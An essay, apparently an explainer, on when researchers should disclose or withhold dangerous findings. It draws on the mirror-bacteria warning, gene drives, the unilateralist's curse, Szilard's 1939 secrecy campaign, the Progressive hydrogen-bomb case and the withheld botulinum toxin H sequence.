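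After the warning, UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop that the US National Academies held at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that scientists involved in the warning had helped found.

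The general public hardly reacted. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's confidential briefing, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. The warning mainly influenced scientists, funders and officials. The group still couldn't have relied on private briefings, because there are too many such people to tell in confidence, and a funder can hardly announce a policy against research that it can't mention.

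Despite agreement not to build a mirror bacterium, researchers still disagree about which research should stop. Adamala would stop short of building mirror versions of ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Ting Zhu, who leads a laboratory in China that works on mirror molecules, thinks these ribosomes are worth developing because they might produce medicines more efficiently. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, reported in July that preventing mirror life was proving harder than people might think. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. For such screening to work, many suppliers would have to cooperate and know at least roughly what to look for.

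The discussion continued into the autumn. *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on kz24.news, reports that RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September.

### What the sceptics say

Some scientists think the danger is too remote to justify so much attention. Markus Schmidt, of the Austrian research company Biofaction, told Marshall (2025, *The story of mirror life*) that nobody has come close to building even an ordinary cell from scratch and that biology has more pressing problems. Zhu also considers mirror organisms far beyond present science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubted the value of raising an alarm so early, according to Scientific American's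 *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He later told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, though he thought it worth studying further.

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who was not an author, defended the timing. She told Marshall that scientists usually consult the public when a technology is almost ready to sell, when so many careers and so much money depend on it that nothing changes. Her argument is stronger if the danger is decades away, because it is easier to persuade people not to start a project than to abandon one.

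Other sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous. Ellington expects it to compete poorly with natural bacteria, and Kathleen Vogel, who studies the difficulties of weapons programmes, suggested that such bacteria might die outside the laboratory. Some scientists point out that certain sugars already occur in nature in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, concedes that the first mirror bacterium would probably be weak, but he thinks a team skilled enough to make one could probably make it hardier.

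Schmidt would rely on built-in controls, such as making the bacterium depend on a nutrient not found in nature. The Think Global Health article replies that someone with moderate training could remove such controls once a mirror bacterium existed. That is a good answer if the worry is sabotage, but the controls could still reduce the danger from an accident.

Nobody can settle most of these disputes without experiments, and the decisive experiment would be to make the organism. The technical report's wording reflects this uncertainty. McCarty and Moorhouse note that "may" and "possible" appear in it hundreds of times.

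The sceptics' arguments count more against a broad moratorium than against the decision to publish. If mirror bacteria would be harmless, some scientists have lost time and perhaps useful research because of publication, but it has not given anyone a weapon. If they would be dangerous, silence would have let the work continue. Publication also let critics outside the group join the argument, including immunologists who might know of a defence the group had overlooked.

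A more troubling possibility is that the warning will interest someone hostile. The article in Think Global Health acknowledges that an extremist group seeking maximum harm could pursue mirror bacteria. Al-Qaeda's leaders took ideas from Western warnings about weapons they couldn't make, and a future group may read this one when the biology has become easier. Publishing the warning was in effect a bet that governments would restrict the necessary steps before then, and the warning can't be withdrawn if they don't.

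### Gene drives in 2014

Esvelt had made a similar decision much more quickly ten years earlier. A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes on to nearly all its offspring, whereas an ordinary gene has about a 50% chance of reaching each one. A few animals carrying a gene drive can therefore spread it through a wild population. In an idealised case where the change does the animals no harm and every offspring inherits it, it could go from 1% of the population to more than 70% in seven generations.

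Esvelt pioneered the use of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to make gene drives. Researchers hope to use them to stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria, but a mistake could affect a species across several countries. In July 2014, Esvelt and his colleagues published the method and called for public discussion and regulation, before anyone had demonstrated a CRISPR drive in the laboratory.

The warning came only just in time. In early 2015, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that they had made a similar system work in fruit flies. Later that year, they joined Esvelt and others in recommending safeguards to keep such animals from escaping. If Esvelt had spent three years consulting people privately, as he and his colleagues later did with mirror bacteria, other laboratories could have bred and perhaps accidentally released such animals before hearing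 of the risk.

He also had less reason to fear misuse. He has argued that gene drives make poor weapons because they take many generations to spread, scientists can detect them by sequencing DNA, and a second drive can overwrite the first. A mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall. But nobody was about to make one, so the group had more time to check its reasoning.

After the idea was public, Esvelt kept working on ways to make it less dangerous. According to Ornes, he argued against using gene drives for profit at least until there were proper safeguards, and he now leads work on drives that affect only a local population.

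### When secrecy should end

These cases suggest three conditions under which a researcher should stop keeping a danger private.

Well-meaning people may be approaching the danger without knowing it. A warning can stop them, but it would only inform somebody who wanted to cause harm. This makes the defence worth more in the worked example. It also favours telling everyone rather than a few people, because the researcher often can't identify those who need the warning. The Australian government's argument about mousepox rested on this condition, as did the decisions about gene drives and mirror bacteria.

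A long delay before misuse is possible can also change whether publishing is justified, even if the eventual danger is just as great. Suppose nobody could use Ines's method for the next ten years. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, there is only about a 35% chance that it would still be private by then. Publishing today would therefore add about 0.035 points of risk, compared with 0.1 if the method were usable immediately, so even the weaker defence would justify publishing. Engineers would also have ten years to prepare.

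Finally, the defence may require many people. Targeted disclosure works when two engineers can redesign a component. But if five hundred people have to know, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will. Telling them then carries nearly all the risk of publication, while defenders outside the group remain uninformed.

The mirror bacteria group could make a good case that all three conditions held, which makes its decision easier to defend but also makes it a poor precedent for publishing in general. In the bird flu case, many laboratories were watching for a pandemic, which favoured openness, but some members of the American board thought that publishing one of the papers would directly enable misuse. A working exploit for a widely used program fails the last two conditions, because anyone can use it at once and the vendor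 can write the fix.

Ines's technology has few designers, so she can start by telling them. If a skilled reader could use her method within weeks, she should probably tell nobody else until the designers have built the safeguard. But she should publish a warning sooner if other companies begin to adopt the dangerous design, since she could no longer reach everyone privately and every new product would make changing the design more expensive. She can decide now which events would lead her to publish, before she gets used to keeping the secret.

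Her third premise can still be true if nobody who learned of the danger could do anything about it, or if everyone who could act is too likely to leak it. But she already has two engineers in mind, and she should tell them unless she has a particular reason to distrust them or to think they couldn't help.

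## When several people hold the same dangerous knowledge

If Ines tells the two engineers, any of the three can publish the method without asking the others, and somebody elsewhere may have found it too. Suppose all these people want what is best for everyone and disagree only about whether publication would do net harm. The method stays private only while they all think it should, so whether it is published depends on the judgment of the person most optimistic about publication.

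When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the action happens more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins but tends to overpay, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

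### The arithmetic of acting alone

Let *V* be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publication does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person publishes if their estimate is above zero.

Suppose *V* is −1, so that nobody should publish. One person makes the mistake only if his error is greater than 1, and the chance of that, *p*, is about 16%. The method stays private only if everyone stays silent, so

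chance of a mistaken release = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The chance that somebody makes a large error in favor of publishing is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. It rises only because more people could make the error, though nobody in the larger group is more reckless or selfish than the lone researcher.

| People who could publish | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
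| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 52% | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

A group is least likely to publish something when the harm is large compared with the errors people make in judging it. But people judging a new danger may make very large errors, so even a disastrous release could belong in the left-hand column.

Even a small chance of error by each scientist adds up across a field. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the laboratory synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, and imagined one scientist in a hundred pursuing work that everyone should leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

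Requiring everyone to agree before the group acts protects it from its most optimistic member, but reverses the bias because the decision then rests with the most pessimistic one. If Ines's institute required five signatures for publication, and publishing were worth +1, there would be a 58% chance that somebody wrongly refused to sign. Bostrom and colleagues count this as another form of the same curse.

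### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should reduce their readiness to act alone by enough to remove the bias. The principle applies equally to people who could block something alone. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it.

The people involved can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In the example with five people and a true value of −1, averaging their estimates would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to about 1%. But they may not know who the others are, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Discussion can also require them to reveal dangerous information. Ines can't ask a stranger whether he has found the same method without telling him something about it, and if he hasn't, she has added one more person who could publish.

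Someone who can't consult the others can adjust her own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction asks what the item is probably worth if her bid is the highest, and bids less. Similarly, Ines can ask what publication is probably worth if she is the only one who favours it. She should plan for that case because her decision changes the outcome only when everybody else stays silent.

How much she should adjust depends on the number of people. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for initiatives whose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The errors in people's estimates are independent and have the same standard deviation. Everyone knows these distributions, knows how many others there are, and expects them to use the same threshold. A person alone should then act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only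 on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1.

If four people use that threshold and the true value is −1, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 50% to about 9%. But they will also sometimes withhold information that would have been worth publishing. If the true value is +1, the chance that at least one of them publishes falls from nearly 100% to about 94%.

Adjusting for the curse changes the decision only for people who expect publication to do slightly more good than harm. A researcher who already expects it to do net harm will stay silent either way. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust an inclination to publish, but it isn't new evidence that publication is dangerous.

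In the remaining approach, people keep their own opinions but defer to others on whether to publish. Letting the group's tallest member decide, for instance, would remove the bias, since one person's errors are as likely to favour silence as publication, but nobody would accept such a rule. A majority vote is more realistic and more accurate. Under the same assumptions, five voters would approve a release worth −1 only about 3% of the time. People who can't hold a vote can imagine one and publish only if they think a majority would agree.

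It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone the decision would affect. They note that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. In Ines's field, that would exclude anyone who saw where the research was heading and stopped. They also consider excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result if he loses, since he would influence the others without accepting the same limits.

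### Szilard's campaign of 1939

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to get a whole field to keep its results private. Szilard had suspected since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and he had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935, he had already suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they disliked the secrecy.

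In January 1939, Szilard heard about the discovery of uranium fission while visiting Princeton. If fission released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a bomb might be possible. Szilard sent a message asking Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the matter secret. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if it meant they might die of it. So they disagreed partly about how to act on a 10% risk, whereas people in the model differ only in their estimates.

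By March, experiments at Columbia had detected the neutrons. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, met in Washington to decide whether to publish. Fermi favoured publication but was outvoted two to one. He said that this was a democracy and that he would abide by the majority's wish, which is what deferring in action means. But the vote couldn't bind Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris, where he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already sent a note to *Nature* reporting that fission released neutrons.

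The exact number of neutrons was still unpublished, and Szilard's friends kept trying to delay publication. They obtained promises of support from two leading British physicists and a Washington laboratory, and they brought in the editor of the main American physics journal. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but agreed to cooperate. At the end of March, Szilard's friends cabled the French team to ask whether it would delay too. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, and on 7 April Joliot gave his final answer that they would publish.

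Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would honor the agreement or that Germany could be kept from learning the results. They could also lose priority, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. A news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already published the same discovery. The request also came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French might have taken one from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, promising a cable if the Americans decided on secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but didn't mention secrecy.

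One refusal was enough to end the effort, as the model predicts. But besides being optimistic about the common good, Joliot had a career and a laboratory to protect. The fear of losing priority would have existed even if everyone had agreed about the danger.

At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided that the Americans should publish as well. Weart attributes this to the French refusal. Szilard remembered another reason: Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew of the work, and had concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told the physicist, who had promised to keep it secret.

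The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared on 22 April. It led a British physicist to warn his government, and German scientists wrote separately to two ministries. Both countries then began official research programmes.

A second attempt in 1940 succeeded. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones and circulated them to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Scientists who would have objected six months earlier agreed to the plan because German troops had since defeated the French army. The plan also worked because one committee decided for everyone in the country, which removed the unilateralist's curse there, though it could not do so for scientists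 abroad.

Weart thinks this secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Earlier in 1940, Pegram had asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that a common material would work in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and tried to use a much rarer material, which they never got enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

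### Rotblat and the hydrogen bomb article

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also recognised in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. Bostrom and colleagues write that he first vowed to tell nobody, then confided in colleagues when the war began because he feared a German bomb. In their account, this unilateral disclosure triggered Britain's atomic bomb project.

Rotblat's role was smaller than that. The British government had received a warning in the spring, after the French paper. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, writes that Rotblat explained his argument to his former professor in Warsaw in August, before the war, and repeated it to James Chadwick, his superior in Liverpool, on his return. Rotblat (1985) said he later learned that other scientists in Britain had had the same idea, some for similar reasons.

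The project would probably have begun even if he had kept quiet, but he had no good way to find out who else knew. He told WGBH that foreign scientists like him faced restrictions on their movement and more or less had to work on their own. People have to know each other to deliberate together, and he could only have guessed what the others thought.

Rotblat later left the American bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Many refugee physicists shared his fear of Germany, so if he was wrong, others were probably wrong for the same reason, and consulting them might not have corrected him.

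Forty years later, an American magazine, *The Progressive*, prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments were thought to know the mechanism, and each had chosen not to reveal it. The magazine's staff worked it out from the information they could find. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War and let a small elite control nuclear policy, and that ending this secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the weapon.

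In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the American government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren accepted that nobody could build such a bomb in a basement, but found that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in developing one. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously restrict free speech, while wrongly allowing it could lead to thermonuclear annihilation.

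Warren treated nuclear annihilation as a risk of publishing the article but not of suppressing it. If the magazine was right that secrecy fuelled the Cold War, suppression could also have made nuclear war more likely. His better argument was that the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details.

He also remarked that the experts' statements showed how wise and patriotic people could hold opposite opinions, which is the kind of disagreement the model describes. Far more people turned out to be able to publish the secret than a few governments and one magazine. Parker (2009), in an article also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, describes how physicists at a national laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The government classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another man explained the secret in a letter to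 a different senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and the magazine ran its article in November 1979.

It is hard to call this a clear case of the curse, because the governments had kept the secret in their own interests, and their silence is therefore weak evidence of whether disclosure would harm humanity. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine or Rotblat did the wrong thing. Their clearest example of a bad result is from 1859, when a landowner released European rabbits in Australia, which many others could have done but hadn't.

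### Whether history favours people who act alone

Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own principle, that much progress seems to have come from people who ignored their contemporaries. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would be wrong, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Many people are glad he didn't.

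"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures. It also suggests widening the vote to include outsiders, who might have supported Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. The principle of conformity could then permit his leak, but it would also be easier to get around, because a researcher who wants to publish can usually think of some wider public that would agree with her.

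A better answer is that Ellsberg's colleagues may not have been judging the common good. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that many of them had taken part in what the papers exposed. The principle of deferring to others applies when they share one's aims, and it gives no reason to defer to people protecting themselves. The papers were also a poor analogy for a method of mass killing. Warren noted that they concerned events at least three years old, and that the government had given no convincing reason to think that publishing them endangered national security.

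The post argues that society already discourages people from acting alone. Dissenters risk losing funding, promotion, friends and sometimes their freedom, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Its examples of people who did great good alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It recommends arguing about specific harms rather than appealing to a general rule.

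Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done more good than harm when people were too deferential for other reasons, but they reply that modern science rewards originality and being first, so scientists may no longer need the extra encouragement. Joliot's fear of losing priority supports this point. The list of heroes can't settle the matter, because it omits people who did harm by acting alone and the good that others failed to do because they conformed.

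The post also accepts that people should be careful about sharing weapons technology. It assumes that its dangers are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals contribute little to them. Neither assumption fits Ines, who thinks she has found a danger that hardly anyone else knows about.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests are meant to catch them. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think will fail. He thinks individuals need to worry about the curse mainly when a disaster is unlikely but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new. All three could apply to Ines, and if she publishes the method, no later stage of testing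 could undo its release.

### Whether rational people already correct for it

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, applies work by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer to argue that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own impressions. Suppose publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and three scientists each form an impression of which it is that is right 75% of the time. One scientist thinks publication is good, but she knows her choice matters only if the other two stay silent. If they would stay silent only because they thought it bad, there are two impressions against her one, and the chance that publication is good is 25%, so she should stay silent too.

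But if all three reason this way, they will all stay silent whatever they think. She then learns nothing from the others' silence and has only her own impression to go on, which favours publishing. So neither always staying silent nor always publishing on a favourable impression is a stable rule. In the stable solution the post describes, people with a favourable impression publish only some of the time, at random. With fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each one with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%.

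Rational scientists do much better than naive ones, though their results are still poor. If publication is harmful, a group of fifteen naive scientists will publish about 99% of the time, and a group of fifteen rational ones about 43%. The rational group will also fail to publish something good about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. The post makes the same point, that even rational, altruistic people do far better by voting.

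Bostrom and colleagues had already said that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse without communicating, but they doubted that real people could do the calculation. Ines would need to know how many others have the method, how good their judgement is and whether they reason as she does. The post cites evidence that people and firms, including firms in government auctions, sometimes behave as the theory predicts. A firm that overpays can learn from its loss and bid less next time, but Ines may face this decision only once, and she won't get a second attempt if she publishes wrongly.

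### When errors are shared, and when nobody else knows

The model assumes that people's errors are independent, which is unlikely if they went to the same universities, read the same papers and talk to each other. In the extreme case where they all make the same error, either all of them publish or none does, so five people are no more likely than one to publish by mistake, but a vote no longer helps.

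The table shows the chance of a mistaken release by five people when the true value is −1. "Partly shared" means a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors.

| How the group decides | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 11% | 16% |

When people share the same errors, acting alone is less dangerous and voting is less useful, so they gain less from conforming. Their agreement is also less informative. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru. The guru's view would look like a large consensus, and everyone who disagreed would look like a unilateralist, even though the 90% contribute only one independent judgement. A closed group of worried researchers can have a milder version of this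 problem.

The commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." If Ines consults the engineers, she could ask each for a separate estimate before she shares hers or they talk to each other. Once they have heard her alarm, their answers will partly reflect it.

If nobody else has the method, *N* is 1 and the unilateralist's curse gives Ines no reason to stay silent. Her estimate may still be wrong, and she may have other reasons for caution, such as a belief that findings like hers usually do more harm than good when published. But if she withholds the method because she is too pessimistic, nobody else can correct the mistake by publishing it.

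Someone who discovers a dangerous method may not know whether others have found it too. The fact that nobody has published it is evidence against publishing only if others have found it and decided to keep quiet. If she thinks it equally likely that she is alone and that three others know, her threshold for publishing should be somewhere between zero and 1.

People who find the method later can also publish it, which strengthens the unilateralist's curse and limits what one researcher's restraint can achieve. If she expects somebody to publish within months whatever she does, she should spend that time getting the engineers started.

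### Keeping someone else's secret

When Ines shows the eleven pages to her colleague, he may decide that the method is harmless and want to publish a rebuttal that describes it. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a post written for AI safety researchers, proposes a rule against this: people should not pass on what the person who told them considers dangerous, even if they disagree. The post uses "exfohazard" for information that is safe for an individual to know but dangerous if widely known.

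Researchers disagree about which dangers are real, and nobody knows who is right. The argument is that if everyone feels free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either the truly dangerous information will leak or people will stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them. The second result would also be bad for Ines, because the people most likely to find a mistake in her reasoning are those who don't already share her fears.

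If people had to honour every demand for secrecy, anyone could forbid anything. The post's example is a stranger who insists that nobody must ever mention birds. The post therefore exempts people who already knew the information or later discover it independently. A comment below the post gives a more exact rule: if someone who thinks a fact is dangerous tells you about it, you must not repeat it until you would have learned it anyway. Under this rule, confiding in someone does not make them more likely to spread the information.

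People can't easily tell when they would have learned something if no one had told them. The post admits that hearing a secret may unconsciously lead a researcher to the same discovery, which he will then think he made independently. He might also use the information in his own work without telling anyone. Szilard's experience shows another risk. A trusted physicist in Illinois knew the results, and Rabi took this as proof that they were no longer secret.

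One commenter thought the rule barred him from discussing research Alice had told him about if a third person, Bob, considered it dangerous. He rightly called that a terrible policy. If any one person's objection could silence everyone, the most pessimistic person would always decide, just as any one signatory can block a publication that needs five signatures. The author replied that only Alice, who had shared the information, could impose the restriction. The commenter accepted this version, though he thought it amounted to the ordinary rule about keeping secrets.

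Even in that form, the rule gives the first person to speak a lot of power. A company that wanted to hide a defect could confide in its most likely critics and then call the information dangerous. Someone who never agreed to keep a secret has less reason to honour the restriction, particularly if other people are in danger and the source refuses to warn them. Having promised beforehand is a stronger reason to stay silent, but it shouldn't prevent someone from telling a person who could stop an imminent disaster.

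Ines can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing terms with her colleague before he reads anything. She could ask him not to publish or repeat the method without her consent, but leave him free to tell a named third person if he thinks she is wrongly withholding a warning. That would give her the outside check she needs, and if he refuses the terms, she can ask somebody else.

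## Judgements that outsiders cannot check

Until somebody else reads the eleven pages, only Ines can judge whether her method works or how much harm publishing it would do. Her fourth premise is that her estimate is reliable enough to act on. Researchers usually test an estimate by letting other people criticize it, but a critic would need the pages Ines is afraid to release in order to refute her.

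### Botulinum toxin H, 2011 to 2015

The botulinum toxin case shows how long such a mistake can last. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the American government stockpiles antitoxins in case terrorists use it. Scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970. Then Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health studied bacteria from a baby with botulism and found what they called type H, a toxin that none of the available antitoxins stopped in mice.

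The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, first asked for the bacteria in 2011, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014). On 29 May 2012, Arnon discussed the discovery with officials from several federal agencies. Leonard Smith, an army scientist, recalled that all the officials wanted the bacteria so they could test existing treatments, and that Arnon was very reluctant to release the bacteria. That September, an official at the National Institutes of Health wrote to Arnon that he was ready to "declare defeat" on what might be a serious gap in the country's defences.

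The team's two papers appeared online on 7 October 2013, without the toxin's genetic sequence. David Hooper, one of the journal's editors, saw no disadvantage apart from the delay in releasing the sequence, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. When NPR (2013) asked whether people who needed the information to develop treatments could get it, he said that was the editors' understanding.

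Other specialists asked for the sequence and didn't get it. Andreas Rummel, of Hannover Medical School, said Arnon told him to search online for Iran and botulinum toxin, which Rummel took to mean that Iranian scientists might use the sequence to make a weapon. Rummel doubted that the sequence alone would pose a threat, and pointed out that without it, laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by the new toxin.

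Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxins for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, also failed to get the bacteria or the sequence. His letter to the journal, *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (Johnson, 2014), argued that the experiments had not established a new type and that the published results pointed to a hybrid of two known ones. He was largely right, but he couldn't prove it without the bacteria or the sequence.

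The CDC finally received the bacteria in January 2014. By December, its tests had shown that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked and had suggested that the toxin was a hybrid (NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014)). Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who already knew some of the CDC's results, published the sequence that month. The full study, by the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, came out in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which might have been less potent, though she called this a guess.

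### What the secrecy cost

Once the CDC had the bacteria, it took at most eleven months to find that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. If it had received the bacteria by the end of 2011 and could have used the same antitoxin then, it would have known by the end of 2012, almost a year before the papers reported a toxin with no treatment. The delay was therefore about two years. Even if Arnon had waited to send the bacteria until the angry email of September 2012, there would have been time to correct the finding before publication.

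Most of this delay came from not sharing the bacteria. Leaving the sequence out of a journal did much less damage, since the CDC could test its antitoxin without it. But Johnson said his laboratory could have used the sequence to make the toxin and study it properly, and other scientists eventually had to work out the sequence again. The partial publication did some good, because it gave Johnson enough information to raise the right doubt, which he could not have done if the team had published nothing.

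Outsiders were also misled about who had approved the secrecy. The journal's editorial said a government committee had reviewed and approved the submission of the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied for the Department of Health and Human Services that officials had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department had told the media that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but later said this was an error. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from emails that NPR obtained under California's public records law, which Arnon had worried somebody would use to get the sequence.

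The department said in its defence that it did not usually find agents of this kind and that it chose to proceed carefully because there was no immediate threat. Yet when the papers came out, David Relman, who later worked on the mirror bacteria warning, wrote that the authors thought the sequence posed "an immediate and unusually serious risk to society". Both statements could be true if the toxin threatened nobody yet but publishing the sequence would have helped someone make it. But if the authors feared that a hostile government might make the toxin, they had a strong reason to let the CDC test the antitoxin quickly.

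Paul Keim, who had chaired the American biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, praised the team for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence. But he thought other laboratories could have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before publication, and the sequence under confidential agreements. He suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could handle such data, or that an agreement could set a date for its release. An expert who reviewed one of the papers for the journal had agreed that immediate release was too risky, but advised the team to wait a year or two and then publish everything. Waiting would probably have spared the public a false alarm, provided somebody had tested the antitoxins in the meantime.

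The California team was partly right. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, existing antitoxins work much less efficiently against this toxin than against the standard ones. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016), including Arnon, still called for stronger antitoxins in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin*. Outside tests had therefore replaced the claim that nothing works with the claim that the stockpile works but something better would be useful, which is much less frightening and more helpful to anyone deciding what to buy.

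### When a whole community keeps its reasons private

The claim about the toxin was at least specific enough for another laboratory to test. A community is harder to correct when its members share conclusions but not the reasons for them.

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some of them work on preventing engineered pandemics. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the movement's online forum, argues that fear of information hazards has made it hard for this group to form sound beliefs. Even senior members disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss. They can't easily explain their standards to newcomers, because explaining why a fact is dangerous may spread it. Junior members therefore defer to their seniors without knowing the reasons.

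The post also says that Open Philanthropy, which funded Esvelt's early work, effectively controlled all efforts to build this community. Its staff were unusually cautious and had little time for private conversations, so newcomers had few opportunities to learn the staff's reasoning, let alone criticise it.

A biosecurity researcher quoted in the post describes a "gospel" of a few approved interventions that dominate junior members' thinking. People kept asking the researcher whether the plan was to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, which can kill germs in the air. The approved ideas may still be good. Someone who wants to avoid discussing particular attacks has good reason to prefer defences that work against many germs, and there may be only a few of those. But a newcomer who hasn't heard the reasons can't tell whether the list is short because experts rejected the alternatives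 or because nobody felt free to suggest any.

Secrecy also makes it hard to compare biological risks with others. The post's example is AI, the movement's other main worry about the long-term future. To decide how to divide money between the two, people would need to estimate how likely each is to cause extinction. For biology, that means asking whether humanity could recover from particular disasters, which many in the community consider hazardous even to think about.

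People who can't give their reasons also make poor advocates. A mentor quoted in the post says that officials and experts outside the movement become suspicious of policy proposals when they aren't allowed to hear the full justification, and that this has already caused a backlash. A professor who sympathised with the movement's aims couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem they couldn't discuss.

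The post uses protective equipment to show how much an official might have to take on trust. A powered respirator, which blows filtered air into a mask or hood, costs at least $500. Buying one for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion, not including storage, and the respirators last only about five years.

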